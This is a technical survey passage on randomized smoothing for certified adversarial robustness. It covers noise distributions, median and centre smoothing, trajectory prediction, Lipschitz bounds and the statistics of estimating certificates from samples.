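*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists both formulas alongside those for other kinds of noise. The Gaussian radius also holds in the ℓ1 norm, so the table compares the certified ℓ1 radii for two labels when each kind of noise has standard deviation 0.5.

| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
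| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 2.20 | 0.86 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, but its radius cannot exceed λ, which is 0.87 here. Laplace noise is best for images that the network almost always gets right. The comparison assumes that p_A is the same under all three types of noise, which may not be true.

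In the running example, the uniform guarantee covers a change of 0.65 to a single colour value, but the Gaussian guarantee does not quite reach it. If an attacker changes 10,000 values by 0.005 each, the ℓ2 norm is 0.5, so the Gaussian guarantee applies. The ℓ1 norm of the same change is 50, far beyond what uniform or Laplace noise can certify.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that, for images a smoothed classifier only just gets right, the best noise has surfaces of equal density that form a *Wulff crystal*. The set of changes open to the attacker determines the crystal's shape. For an ℓ1 attacker it is a cube, which agrees with the first row of the table. The theorem doesn't extend to images with p_A well above one half, although the same noise also worked well there in experiments.

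The noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Hong and colleagues give each pixel its own noise level, which stretches the certified ball into an ellipsoid. If half the pixels receive Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and the rest receive σ = 1, then a prediction with p_A = 0.9 is certified against changes of up to 0.64 confined to the first half, or up to 1.28 confined to the second. The largest ball that fits inside this ellipsoid still has radius 0.64, because the weaker noise limits it.

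### Predicting a number: the median

When a model predicts a number, such as the position of an object's left edge, a vote makes little sense because every noisy copy may give a slightly different value. One can average the outputs instead, but the guarantee is weak when the possible outputs cover a wide range. Suppose the edge can lie anywhere from 0 to 640 pixels, the average prediction is 320, and the attack is 1.44 times as large as σ. From the average and range alone, one can guarantee only that the average stays between 48 and 592. This is because the network might predict 0 on half of the noisy copies and 640 on the other half, in which case the attack could raise the share of 640s from 50 to 92.5 per cent.

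*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median instead. Its proof applies the half-space bound to events of the form "the prediction is at most t". Choose t so that a share Φ(r/σ) of the original predictions are at most t. After an attack of size r, at least Φ(r/σ − r/σ) = Φ(0), or one half, of the predictions are still at most t, so the median can't be higher than t. By the same reasoning, the median can't fall below the value that marks off the lowest Φ(−r/σ) of the original predictions.

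For an attack 1.44 times as large as σ, the median therefore stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the predictions on the unattacked image. If these predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 320 pixels and a standard deviation of 5, the guaranteed range is 313 to 327. Here the output tolerance ε is a distance in pixels that depends on how closely the noisy predictions agree.

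Chiang and colleagues applied this to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They treated each box's four coordinates and label as separate numbers and certified each one. A box counted as certifiably correct if its label could not change and even the worst box within the guaranteed limits matched the true one. Two boxes matched if their shared area was more than half of the total area they covered.

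They tested the detector YOLOv3 on the 5,000 test images of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with σ = 0.25 and attacks of ℓ2 norm up to 0.36. The score was average precision, which combines the share of real objects found with the share of detections that are correct. Without an attack, the original detector scored 48.7 per cent and the smoothed one about 32 per cent. The guaranteed score under attack was only 4.2 per cent, and it fell to 0.4 per cent without a second network that removed most of the noise from each image before detection.

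An actual attack lowered the share of real objects the detector found by only 1.1 per cent, so Chiang and colleagues think the guarantee is loose. This is plausible because they bound each coordinate separately and then assume the worst combination. But the attack took only 20 steps and averaged over five noise samples, so its failure is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

### Predicting a set or an image: the centre

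A median requires outputs that can be ordered. Sets of pixels and generated images have no natural order, but one can usually measure a distance between two of them. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) showed that such a distance is enough. The method finds the smallest ball that contains the output on a noisy copy with probability at least one half, and returns the ball's centre.

A ball around this centre bounds the effect of an attack of size r if it contains more than a fraction Φ(r/σ) of the original outputs (66 per cent for σ = 0.5 and r = 0.2). By the half-space bound, more than half of the outputs then still lie in the ball after the attack, so the attack can move the returned centre by at most 2ρ, where ρ is the ball's radius.

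In the proof, the ball of radius ρ around the original centre holds more than half of the outputs after the attack, so the smallest ball that holds half has a radius of at most ρ. The probabilities of these two balls add up to more than 1, so the balls share at least one output. That output is within ρ of both centres, so the centres are at most 2ρ apart.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output whose median distance to the others is smallest. This raises the bound from 2ρ to 3ρ. Sampling also introduces a chance of error, which they set at 1 per cent for each certificate.

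One of their tests used a face detector that returns a box. For changes of ℓ2 norm up to 0.2, they report a guarantee that the boxes for the clean and attacked images overlap by at least 80 per cent, measured as shared area divided by total area. Distance here is 1 minus the overlap, so the output tolerance is ε = 0.2 at radius α = 0.2. The guarantee compares the two predictions with each other, not with the true position of the face, so if the box for the clean image is wrong, the box for the attacked image can be wrong too.

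### Predicting where a pedestrian will walk

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to models that predict pedestrians' paths for self-driving cars. The input lists the recent positions of one pedestrian and the people nearby, and an attacker can alter these positions slightly. Many of these models are already random and propose several possible paths for the same input.

Zhang and colleagues turn the problem back into one with two labels by checking whether the average distance between the predicted path and the pedestrian's actual path, over all time steps, is within a safety distance s. They define two requirements. "Robustness for all possible predictions" requires every path that the model might propose to be within s of the actual path. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" requires this only of the proposed path closest to the actual one.

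For either requirement, let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the input meets it. If p is above one half, the two-label theorem gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). If the positions change by less than this radius, more than half of the noisy copies still meet the requirement.

This guarantee covers only the majority vote on whether predictions are safe. The system groups the proposals and returns a single representative path, which could therefore leave the safe region even if most noisy copies still pass. The calculation also needs the pedestrian's true future path, so developers can use it to evaluate a model on recorded data, but a car can't use it on the road.

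In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace "every path" with at least 99 per cent of paths, which they check by drawing 1,000 proposals for each noisy copy. They tested four models on a recorded street scene with σ = 0.3. At a safety distance of 2 metres, Trajectron++ and MID had a certified radius of 0.73, the largest that 1,000 noisy copies could establish. AgentFormer and MemoNet got no certificate at 2 metres, but reached 0.70 and 0.56 at 5 metres. One reason for the failures at 2 metres is that some models deliberately propose paths in many directions, and these can't all be close to the one that the pedestrian took.

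The radius limits the combined change to everyone's positions, whereas the definitions in *TrajRS* allow a change of that size for each person separately. With one pedestrian and three neighbours, four separate changes of size r have a combined ℓ2 norm of 2r. A combined radius of 0.73 therefore protects against individual changes of only about 0.37 metres. Spreading a change of that size evenly over a person's eight recorded positions shifts each position by 13 centimetres.

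## How the definition relates to Lipschitz continuity

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest multiple that works is its *Lipschitz constant*:

L = the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of different inputs x and x′.

For a smooth function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope. The ordinary half-space classifier sign(x₁) has no Lipschitz constant, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary get different labels however close they are. With noise of σ = 0.5, the probability of "+" is Φ(2x₁), which is steepest at the boundary, where its slope is 0.80.

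This is the *global* constant. A *local* constant covers only inputs near a given x and can be much smaller. Within 0.1 of x₁ = 1, for example, the slope of Φ(2x₁) is at most 0.16.

The local Lipschitz constant has two definitions. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, compare every pair of points in the region, whereas Zhong and Tandon compare each point only with x itself. Suppose a function is 0 from z = 0 to z = 0.9 and then rises linearly to 1 at z = 1. On that interval the first constant is 10 and the second, taken at z = 0, is 1. The second is enough to certify robustness at x, because that only requires comparing altered inputs with x.

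### From one property to the other

Suppose a randomised classifier M is Lipschitz with constant L, using total variation as the distance between output distributions. Changing the input by at most α then changes the output distribution by at most Lα, so M is (ε, γ)-robust at every radius α, with ε = Lα and γ = 0. If L = 0.8, ε is 0.08 at radius 0.1 and 0.4 at radius 0.5.

Conversely, M is Lipschitz with constant L if it meets the 2021 definition, which allows no exceptions, at every radius α, with ε = Lα. For any two inputs, setting α to the distance between them makes the guarantee the Lipschitz inequality.

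A guarantee at a single radius is weaker than Lipschitz continuity. Suppose M has tolerance ε at radius α without exceptions, and let x and x′ be a distance d apart. We can go from x to x′ in a straight line in d/α steps, rounded up, each no longer than α. Each step changes the output by at most ε, so by the triangle inequality, the outputs at x and x′ differ by at most ε times the number of steps. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.08, two inputs 0.25 apart need three steps, so their outputs differ by at most 0.24.

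When d is at least α, rounding up at most doubles the number of steps, so the outputs differ by at most (2ε/α) × d. Over distances of α or more, M therefore behaves like a Lipschitz function with constant 2ε/α.

The output can change abruptly within the guarantee's radius. Suppose M returns "+" with probability 0.50 when x₁ is negative and 0.58 otherwise. This probability never changes by more than 0.08, so M meets the guarantee with ε = 0.08. But the whole change happens at x₁ = 0, so M has no Lipschitz constant. A tolerance of 0.08 at radius 0.1 is therefore no reason to expect a smaller tolerance at radius 0.01.

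The walk also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the Rényi divergence does not. Under Gaussian noise, a change of size r produces a divergence of λr²/(2σ²), so the divergences for two such steps add up to λr²/σ². A single change of size 2r produces a divergence of 2λr²/σ², twice that sum. One therefore has to convert a Rényi guarantee to total variation before chaining steps.

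With γ above zero, even the bound over long distances fails. For example, if x₁ follows the standard normal distribution, sign(x₁) has ε = 0 and γ = 0.08 at radius 0.1. Going from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 1 takes 20 steps of length 0.1. If the ε bound held at every input, the label could not change along the way, because 20 × 0 = 0. The label changes at x₁ = 0 because the bound need not hold for inputs within 0.1 of that boundary. Moving the boundary to where data are rare makes γ arbitrarily small, but the label still changes abruptly there.

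### Why noise makes any score Lipschitz

Gaussian noise gives Lipschitz continuity, the stronger of the two properties. Let h be any function of the image with values between 0 and 1, such as the network's score for "stop sign", or a function that is 1 when the network answers "stop sign" and 0 otherwise. Let H(x) be the average of h(x + Z) over Gaussian noise Z of level σ. Then H is Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm with constant 1/(σ√(2π)), even if h is discontinuous.

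Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove a result of this kind with Stein's lemma. Moving x shifts the density of the noisy copies, so one can differentiate the density and leave h alone. For a direction v of length 1, the slope of H at x is

E[⟨v, Z⟩ × h(x + Z)] / σ².

Here ⟨v, Z⟩ is the component of the noise along v, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The expectation is largest when h is 1 where ⟨v, Z⟩ is positive and 0 where it is negative. Its value is then the mean of the positive part of ⟨v, Z⟩, which is σ/√(2π). Dividing by σ² gives the constant 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.80 at σ = 0.5. The noisy half-space classifier reaches this slope at its boundary, so no smaller constant works for every h.

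The probability that the randomised classifier's answer falls in any given set of labels is also an average of this kind, so the classifier is Lipschitz in total variation, with γ = 0 and ε = α/(σ√(2π)) at every radius α. At α = σ = 0.5, this gives ε = 0.40, slightly more than the exact value of 0.38.

Salman and colleagues give a constant twice as large, √(2/π) for σ = 1. Their proof replaces h with 1 and ⟨v, Z⟩ with its absolute value, which allows for an h that drops to −1 where ⟨v, Z⟩ is negative. The resulting bound is valid but halves the radius one can certify. Their next lemma implies the smaller constant. They also say that the two lemmas give the same guarantee when p_A − p_B is small, which is correct only with the smaller constant.

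The larger constant has spread to *Lecture 14* (2019), a set of lecture notes on certified defences, and to *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023). Delattre and colleagues (2023) give the smaller constant, but credit the improvement to an extra assumption that the base classifier is itself Lipschitz. The proof above doesn't need that assumption.

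### A change of scale that recovers the full radius

A smoothed score can only fall at the rate of 0.80 when it is near one half. Write φ for the standard normal density and p for the value of H(x). The slope of H at x is at most

φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ.

With σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.80 at p = 0.5, 0.35 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.99.

To prove it, we maximise the same expectation as before, but only over functions h whose average under the noise is p. The best h is 1 on the half-space ⟨v, Z⟩ > −σΦ⁻¹(p), where ⟨v, Z⟩ is largest, and 0 elsewhere. If h had weight outside this half-space, moving it inside would keep the average at p and raise the expectation. For the half-space, the expectation is σφ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and dividing by σ² gives the limit.

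The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 just enough to cancel this variation. Its slope at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(H(x)) has slope at most 1/σ everywhere. For the noisy half-space classifier, Φ⁻¹ turns the S-shaped curve Φ(2x₁) into the straight line 2x₁.

A change of size r to the input therefore moves Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability by at most r/σ. The Neyman-Pearson proof gives the same limits because its worst case is the same half-space. The certified radius is therefore the R of Cohen and colleagues.

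*Lecture 14* and the 2023 paper on text classification both print this constant as σ, but it should be 1/σ, as in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019). More noise makes the score change more slowly, so the constant must fall as σ rises. In the running example, the misprint would give a radius of 2.56, which is four times too large, although the theorem in the lecture notes states the correct radius.

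### The running example under every argument

If each label's score has Lipschitz constant L, the leading score can't fall, and no other score can rise, by half the gap between them until the change reaches

(p_A − p_B) / (2L).

In the running example, L = 0.80 and this plain Lipschitz radius is 0.50. The table compares it with the radii from the earlier arguments for two labels and σ = 0.5.

| Argument | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
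|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.030 | 0.195 | 0.277 |
| Plain Lipschitz constant | 0.125 | 0.501 | 0.614 |
| Total variation | 0.126 | 0.524 | 0.659 |
| Neyman-Pearson, or Φ⁻¹ of the score | 0.127 | 0.641 | 1.163 |

PixelDP comes last because of its crude formula for the noise and its separate bounds on labels whose probabilities must add up to 1.

The other arguments all give the shortest distance over which the "stop sign" score could fall from 0.9 to 0.5. They differ in how steep a slope they allow. The plain Lipschitz argument assumes the steepest possible slope, 0.80, over the whole distance. No smoothed score can fall that steeply throughout, because its slope can reach 0.80 only where the score is one half.

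The total variation argument does not use the starting point, so it must allow for a fall from 0.7 to 0.3, whose average slope is 0.76. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 begins at a slope of 0.35 and reaches 0.80 only at the end, so its average slope is at most 0.62. The Neyman-Pearson and Φ⁻¹ arguments use this lower figure.

When p_A is 0.6, the starting point hardly matters because the probability stays near one half throughout its fall. As p_A tends to 1, the plain Lipschitz radius approaches 0.63 and the total variation radius 0.67, while R grows without limit.

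### Networks built with a small constant

One can also make the network itself Lipschitz and add no noise. Let f(x) be the list of scores the network gives to the labels, and suppose this list has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. The *margin* is the highest score minus the second highest. Delattre and colleagues' 2023 paper reproduces a certificate from 2018 by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, under which no change of ℓ2 norm below

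margin / (√2 × L)

can alter the label.

The √2 appears because the attacker can lower one score and raise another at the same time. Moving the score vector a distance m changes the difference between two scores by at most √2 × m, which happens when one falls by m/√2 and the other rises by m/√2. If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 0.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the radius, because it also multiplies L by ten.

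Like the smoothed classifier, a Lipschitz-continuous classifier gives each input a fixed label, so its guarantee must allow for a share γ of inputs that are exceptions. At radius α, γ is at most the share of inputs with a margin of √2 × Lα or less, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

Finding L is the hard part. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the *spectral norm* of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has constant 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the network, but often a very loose one. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave the input unchanged. Their true constant is therefore 1, but the product of their constants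 is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product exceeds a million.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) show how large the gap is in practice in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. They compared the product with an estimate of the local constant for ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, and LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant. They estimated the local constant by searching for the steepest change near an input.

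| Network and noise level in training | Estimated local constant | Product over layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, no noise | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110, σ = 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |
| LiResNet, no noise | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a product of 23 billion certifies a radius of less than one ten-billionth. The exact Lipschitz constant is not a practical alternative because calculating it is NP-hard, which means that no known method does so efficiently for large networks.

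Designers therefore control the constant during training. Some penalize large constants in the loss, and others use *orthogonal* weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Each orthogonal layer has a constant of 1, so the product over any number of them is also 1.

This kind of certificate needs one run of the network and no sampling, so its certification error η is zero. In Delattre and colleagues' 2023 paper, it took 0.004 seconds per image, while smoothing the same network with 10,000 noisy copies took 0.9 seconds. However, the classifying network itself must satisfy the limit on L, and a tight limit can reduce accuracy. *Lecture 14* contrasts this with smoothing, which takes a network with no such limit and makes its output Lipschitz afterwards.

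### SPLITZ: noise after a stable first layer

SPLITZ, by Zhong and Tandon, combines a Lipschitz bound with random noise by splitting the network in two. The first part has a small local Lipschitz constant. The second part classifies noisy copies of the first part's output, and the most common class becomes the prediction. PixelDP and the method of Pinot and colleagues also allow noise inside the network, but they use one sensitivity bound for all inputs, while SPLITZ uses a separate bound for each image.

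Let R be the certified radius at the layer where the noise enters, and let L(ρ) be the local constant of the first part within distance ρ of the image. A change of size r ≤ ρ moves the signal at that layer by at most L(ρ) × r, so the label is safe if this is below R. The certified radius for the image is therefore

the largest value, over all ρ, of min{R / L(ρ), ρ}.

The second term is needed because L(ρ) is valid only within distance ρ. Suppose R = 0.64 and L(ρ) is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 at ρ = 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. The certified radii are then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The middle value of ρ gives the largest radius because a small ρ limits the radius directly and a large ρ reduces it by raising L(ρ).

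The guarantee requires a proven upper bound on L(ρ), so Zhong and Tandon keep the first part of the network short, with one convolutional layer and a ReLU capped above. They calculate which ReLU units stay constant for every image in the ball and leave those out of the spectral norm. Training penalises any local Lipschitz constant above a threshold, which they set at 0.5.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The two columns for other methods show the best result at each radius, and some of those methods used additional training data.

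| Certified radius | Plain smoothing | Best other method, no extra data | SPLITZ | Best other method, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 0.50 | 43.0 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 32.0 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 51.9 |
| 1.00 | 22.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 39.6 |

Zhong and Tandon write that SPLITZ beats the best existing methods at every radius on CIFAR-10, but at the two smaller radii this holds only against methods that use no extra data. On ImageNet, SPLITZ led by 31.2 to 30.4 per cent at radius 2.0 on 1,000 test images. Sampling error alone is about 1.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

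Adding noise of level σ after a layer that only halves every number is equivalent to adding noise of level 2σ to the image. A small Lipschitz constant in the first part is therefore not a gain in itself, and comparisons at equal σ are misleading. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 2.06 for SPLITZ and 0.93 for the best earlier method, but SPLITZ may effectively have used more noise. The CIFAR-10 table is fairer because it takes each method's best result over several noise levels, but those levels stopped at σ = 1, and a shrinking first layer can raise the effective noise above that.

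Zhong and Tandon also tried an orthogonal first layer followed by ordinary smoothing, which reached 19.2 per cent at radius 1.0, compared with 22.0 per cent for ordinary smoothing alone. There is little reason to expect much from the orthogonal layer. Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so rotating an image and then adding noise is equivalent to adding noise and then rotating.

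### Smoothing a network that is already Lipschitz

The proofs for smoothing allow the base classifier's score to drop from 1 to 0 at a single boundary. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, it needs a distance of at least 1/L to make that drop, and the worst case becomes a ramp. The smoothed score is steepest at the middle of the ramp, where its slope is L times the probability that the noise stays on the ramp. Delattre and colleagues' bound from 2023 expresses this. For scores between 0 and 1, the smoothed score has Lipschitz constant at most

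L × (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1).

The combined bound is always below both L and the constant from smoothing alone. With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.8, each of those is 0.80 and the combined bound is 0.63, which would raise the plain Lipschitz radius in the running example from 0.50 to 0.63. The reduction is greatest when the two constants are equal, as here, and is never more than 21 per cent. With L = 5 and the same noise, the combined bound is 0.793, barely below the 0.80 from smoothing alone.

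Delattre and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with a network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 5. They chose σ to make the two constants equal, and they let the scores sum to 3 instead of 1, which preserves larger margins. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent under the margin certificate, using the constant from each source.

| Certified radius | Network alone | Smoothing alone | Both |
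|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.25 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 39.1 |
| 0.50 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 13.5 |

The combination is clearly better than either constant alone. But all three columns use plain Lipschitz constants rather than the Φ⁻¹ scale, so the table doesn't show an advantage over ordinary randomised smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' method certified 43 per cent at radius 0.5 with a different network.

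The same paper's main method, LVM-RS, uses the standard radius R and does not require a known Lipschitz constant. It instead uses the fact that a score with Lipschitz constant L has variance at most σ²L² under the noise, and a score that varies less is easier to estimate from a finite sample. Counting votes gives the largest margins and the largest variance, while averaging softer scores reduces both. For each image, LVM-RS tests several ways of turning the network's outputs into scores on a small sample of noisy copies, and keeps the one with the largest certified radius.

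LVM-RS works on networks that others have already trained. With a strong existing classifier that removes the noise before labelling the image, it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3 to 60.2 per cent at radius 0.5 and from 29.9 to 32.4 per cent at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by 2.3 points at radius 1.0 but did not improve it at radius 1.5.

Delattre and colleagues (2025) apply the ramp argument to the Φ⁻¹ scale, which can give a larger radius than R. If the network's scores in the running example had a proven Lipschitz constant of 0.8, the radius would rise from 0.64 to about 0.80. With a constant of 4, close to the estimate for LiResNet trained on noisy images, it would rise only to 0.65. The benefit is larger when σ is small. At σ = 0.12, the level they used for LiResNet, a constant of 4 raises the radius from 0.154 to 0.180.

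The difficulty is again proving the constant. A search for the steepest change may miss it, so the search gives only a lower estimate of the local constant, while the certificate needs an upper bound. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that their improved radii are approximations, not guarantees. They offer these approximations as a partial explanation of why smoothed networks withstand attacks well beyond their certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the adjusted figures came closer to the accuracy they measured under projected gradient descent. However, they didn't attack the smoothed classifier directly, and they expect that a direct attack would lower the measured accuracy, so the weakness of the attack may explain part of the gap.

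## Estimating the guarantee from a finite number of samples

The certified radius depends on p_A, which must be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. An unlucky sample can make the estimate of p_A too high, and the certificate may then be wrong.

A full statement about a smoothed classifier therefore involves three probabilities, each with a different source of chance.

| Symbol | What varies | What it measures |
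|---|---|---|
| p_A | the noise added to one image | how often the network gives its most frequent label |
| η | the whole set of noisy copies behind one certificate | how often the procedure certifies too large a radius |
| γ | the image | how often the label can change within the radius |

The same model can have p_A = 0.9 on one image, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.4. A p_A of 0.9 doesn't mean that the certificate has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Drawing more noisy copies improves the estimate of p_A but doesn't change p_A itself. Even if every certificate is correct, γ can be large.

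### Certify or abstain

Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess at A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get this label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from the count, with an error probability of at most η = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

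Step 2 needs new copies because the winning label's share of the votes in step 1 often overstates its probability. If a network chose among ten labels at random, the winner of 100 votes would typically have about 15, although each label's expected count is 10. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because the guessed label then has a probability of at most one half, so its lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most η.

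Step 3 uses the *Clopper-Pearson* bound, the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability η. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "stop sign". If p_A were 0.867, a count of 900 or more would have probability 0.001, so 0.867 is the lower bound for η = 0.001. The table shows how the bound and the radius grow with the number of copies in the running example, where σ = 0.5 and the true radius from p_A = 0.9 is 0.641. The last column gives the radius when every copy gets the same label.

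| Noisy copies | Lower bound, 90% agree | Radius, 90% agree | Radius, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

If the smoothed label can change within some radius of an image, the procedure certifies that radius with probability at most η, the error probability. Setting η = 0.001 does not guarantee that 99.9 per cent of certificates are correct. If a network were robust at none of 10,000 images, the procedure could still certify ten of them on average, and all ten certificates would be wrong.

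### The ceiling on the radius

If the network gives label A with probability p, then n noisy copies all get label A with probability pⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound is therefore η^(1/n), and no image can have a certified radius above

σΦ⁻¹(η^(1/n)).

With η = 0.001, this ceiling is 2.46σ for 1,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000. It applies even to a network whose true radius is infinite because it gives every image the same label.

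The ceiling rises very slowly as the number of copies grows. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000 for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ. Accepting a larger error probability hardly helps. With 100,000 copies, raising η to 0.05 lifts the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 4.01σ.

The ceiling explains why plots of certified accuracy suddenly drop to zero. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29 per cent of test images at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2.0. With 100,000 copies the ceiling is 1.91, so no image could have been certified at 2.0 with any network. A larger σ raises the ceiling but makes the images harder to classify.

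### Predictions in use

The certificate applies to the exact smoothed classifier, which is impossible to compute in practice. Cohen and colleagues approximate it with a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the input, typically 100. The system returns the leading label only if a statistical test rules out a tie between the top two labels, and abstains otherwise. The probability that it returns a label other than the exact classifier's is at most η.

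Such a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. With σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12 per cent of test images with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000.

An attacker can cause these abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the running example, a change of size 0.6 can lower the probability of "stop sign" to 0.53. The exact label is still "stop sign", as the certificate guarantees. But with η = 0.001, at least 67 of 100 copies must receive the same label, so the system would abstain more than 99 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A's probability stays well above that of any other label.

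### From test images to an exception share

Establishing the randomised classifier's output tolerance does not require this sampling, because ε can be calculated from α and σ alone, with γ = 0. For the smoothed classifier, one has to estimate γ from test images.

Suppose the procedure certifies 300 of 500 test images at radius α. It abstains on the other 200 or gives them a smaller radius. All 200 count as exceptions, although some may be robust, so γ on the test set is at most 0.4 if the 300 certificates are correct.

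Some of the 300 certified images may not be robust at radius α. Each image that isn't robust gets a certificate with probability at most 0.001, and there are at most 500 such images in the test set. The chance of more than two wrong certificates is therefore below 1.5 per cent. With at least 98.5 per cent confidence, at least 298 of the 500 images are robust, and γ on the test set is at most 0.404.

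Cohen and colleagues give a general formula for this correction. If a share c of m test images is certified, then with probability at least 1 − β the share that is truly robust is at least

(c − η − √(2η(1 − η) log(1/β)/m) − log(1/β)/(3m)) / (1 − η).

With β = 0.05 this gives 59.4 per cent, or γ ≤ 0.406. They count only correctly classified images, so their bound is on the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust. The argument also holds without labels, which is necessary here because γ is defined by whether the prediction changes.

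A claim about the data distribution must also account for chance in which test images were chosen. If the images are an independent sample, one can apply the Clopper-Pearson bound again, to the images themselves. For example, if 300 of 500 images are certified, the probability that a new image will be certified is at least 0.563, with 95 per cent confidence.

To correct for wrong certificates, let q be the share of images in the distribution that are truly robust. A new image gets a certificate with probability at most q + (1 − q)η, so

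q ≥ (0.563 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.562.

The smoothed classifier is therefore (α, 0.44)-robust in the fixed-label sense, with 95 per cent confidence. Nearly all of the increase from 0.40 to 0.44 comes from the small number of images, and wrong certificates add less than a tenth of a percentage point. If 6,000 of 10,000 images were certified, the bound would be 0.41. These figures assume that nobody used the test images to choose the network or σ.

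Dividing the error probability among the images limits the chance that any of the certificates is wrong. For 500 images, setting η = 0.001/500 for each keeps that chance to at most 0.001. With 100,000 copies, this lowers the radius in the running example only from 0.632 to 0.628.

### Getting the same guarantee from fewer samples

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) improves both the lower bound and the decision about when to stop sampling.

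The Clopper-Pearson bound is more cautious than it needs to be. A vote over n copies has only n + 1 possible counts, so the bound can have an error rate of exactly η for at most n + 1 values of p_A. With 100 copies and η = 0.001, it is never wrong when p_A is above 0.93. Voráček uses up the unused error by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1. For a count of k, the new bound is the value of p_A at which

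P(more than k votes) + W × P(exactly k votes) = η.

At W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and a smaller W gives a higher one. The error rate is now exactly η, and Voráček proves that no other bound with this error rate is better at excluding values that are too low. After 1,000 unanimous votes, W = 0.5 raises the certified radius from 2.46σ to 2.50σ, and any W below η makes it unlimited. W must be drawn only once, because redrawing it until the radius looks good would break the guarantee.

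Stopping early gives larger savings. Many evaluations test only whether an image is robust at one chosen radius. In the running example, radius 0.5 requires p_A to be above Φ(1) = 0.841, and far fewer than 100,000 copies are often enough to decide whether it is. But one can't check the Clopper-Pearson bound after every vote and stop when it is high enough, because each check adds another chance of error.

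A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − η all the intervals contain p_A. One way to build it is to recalculate the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, with an error probability of η/(k(k + 1)) after 2^k votes. These probabilities add up to η.

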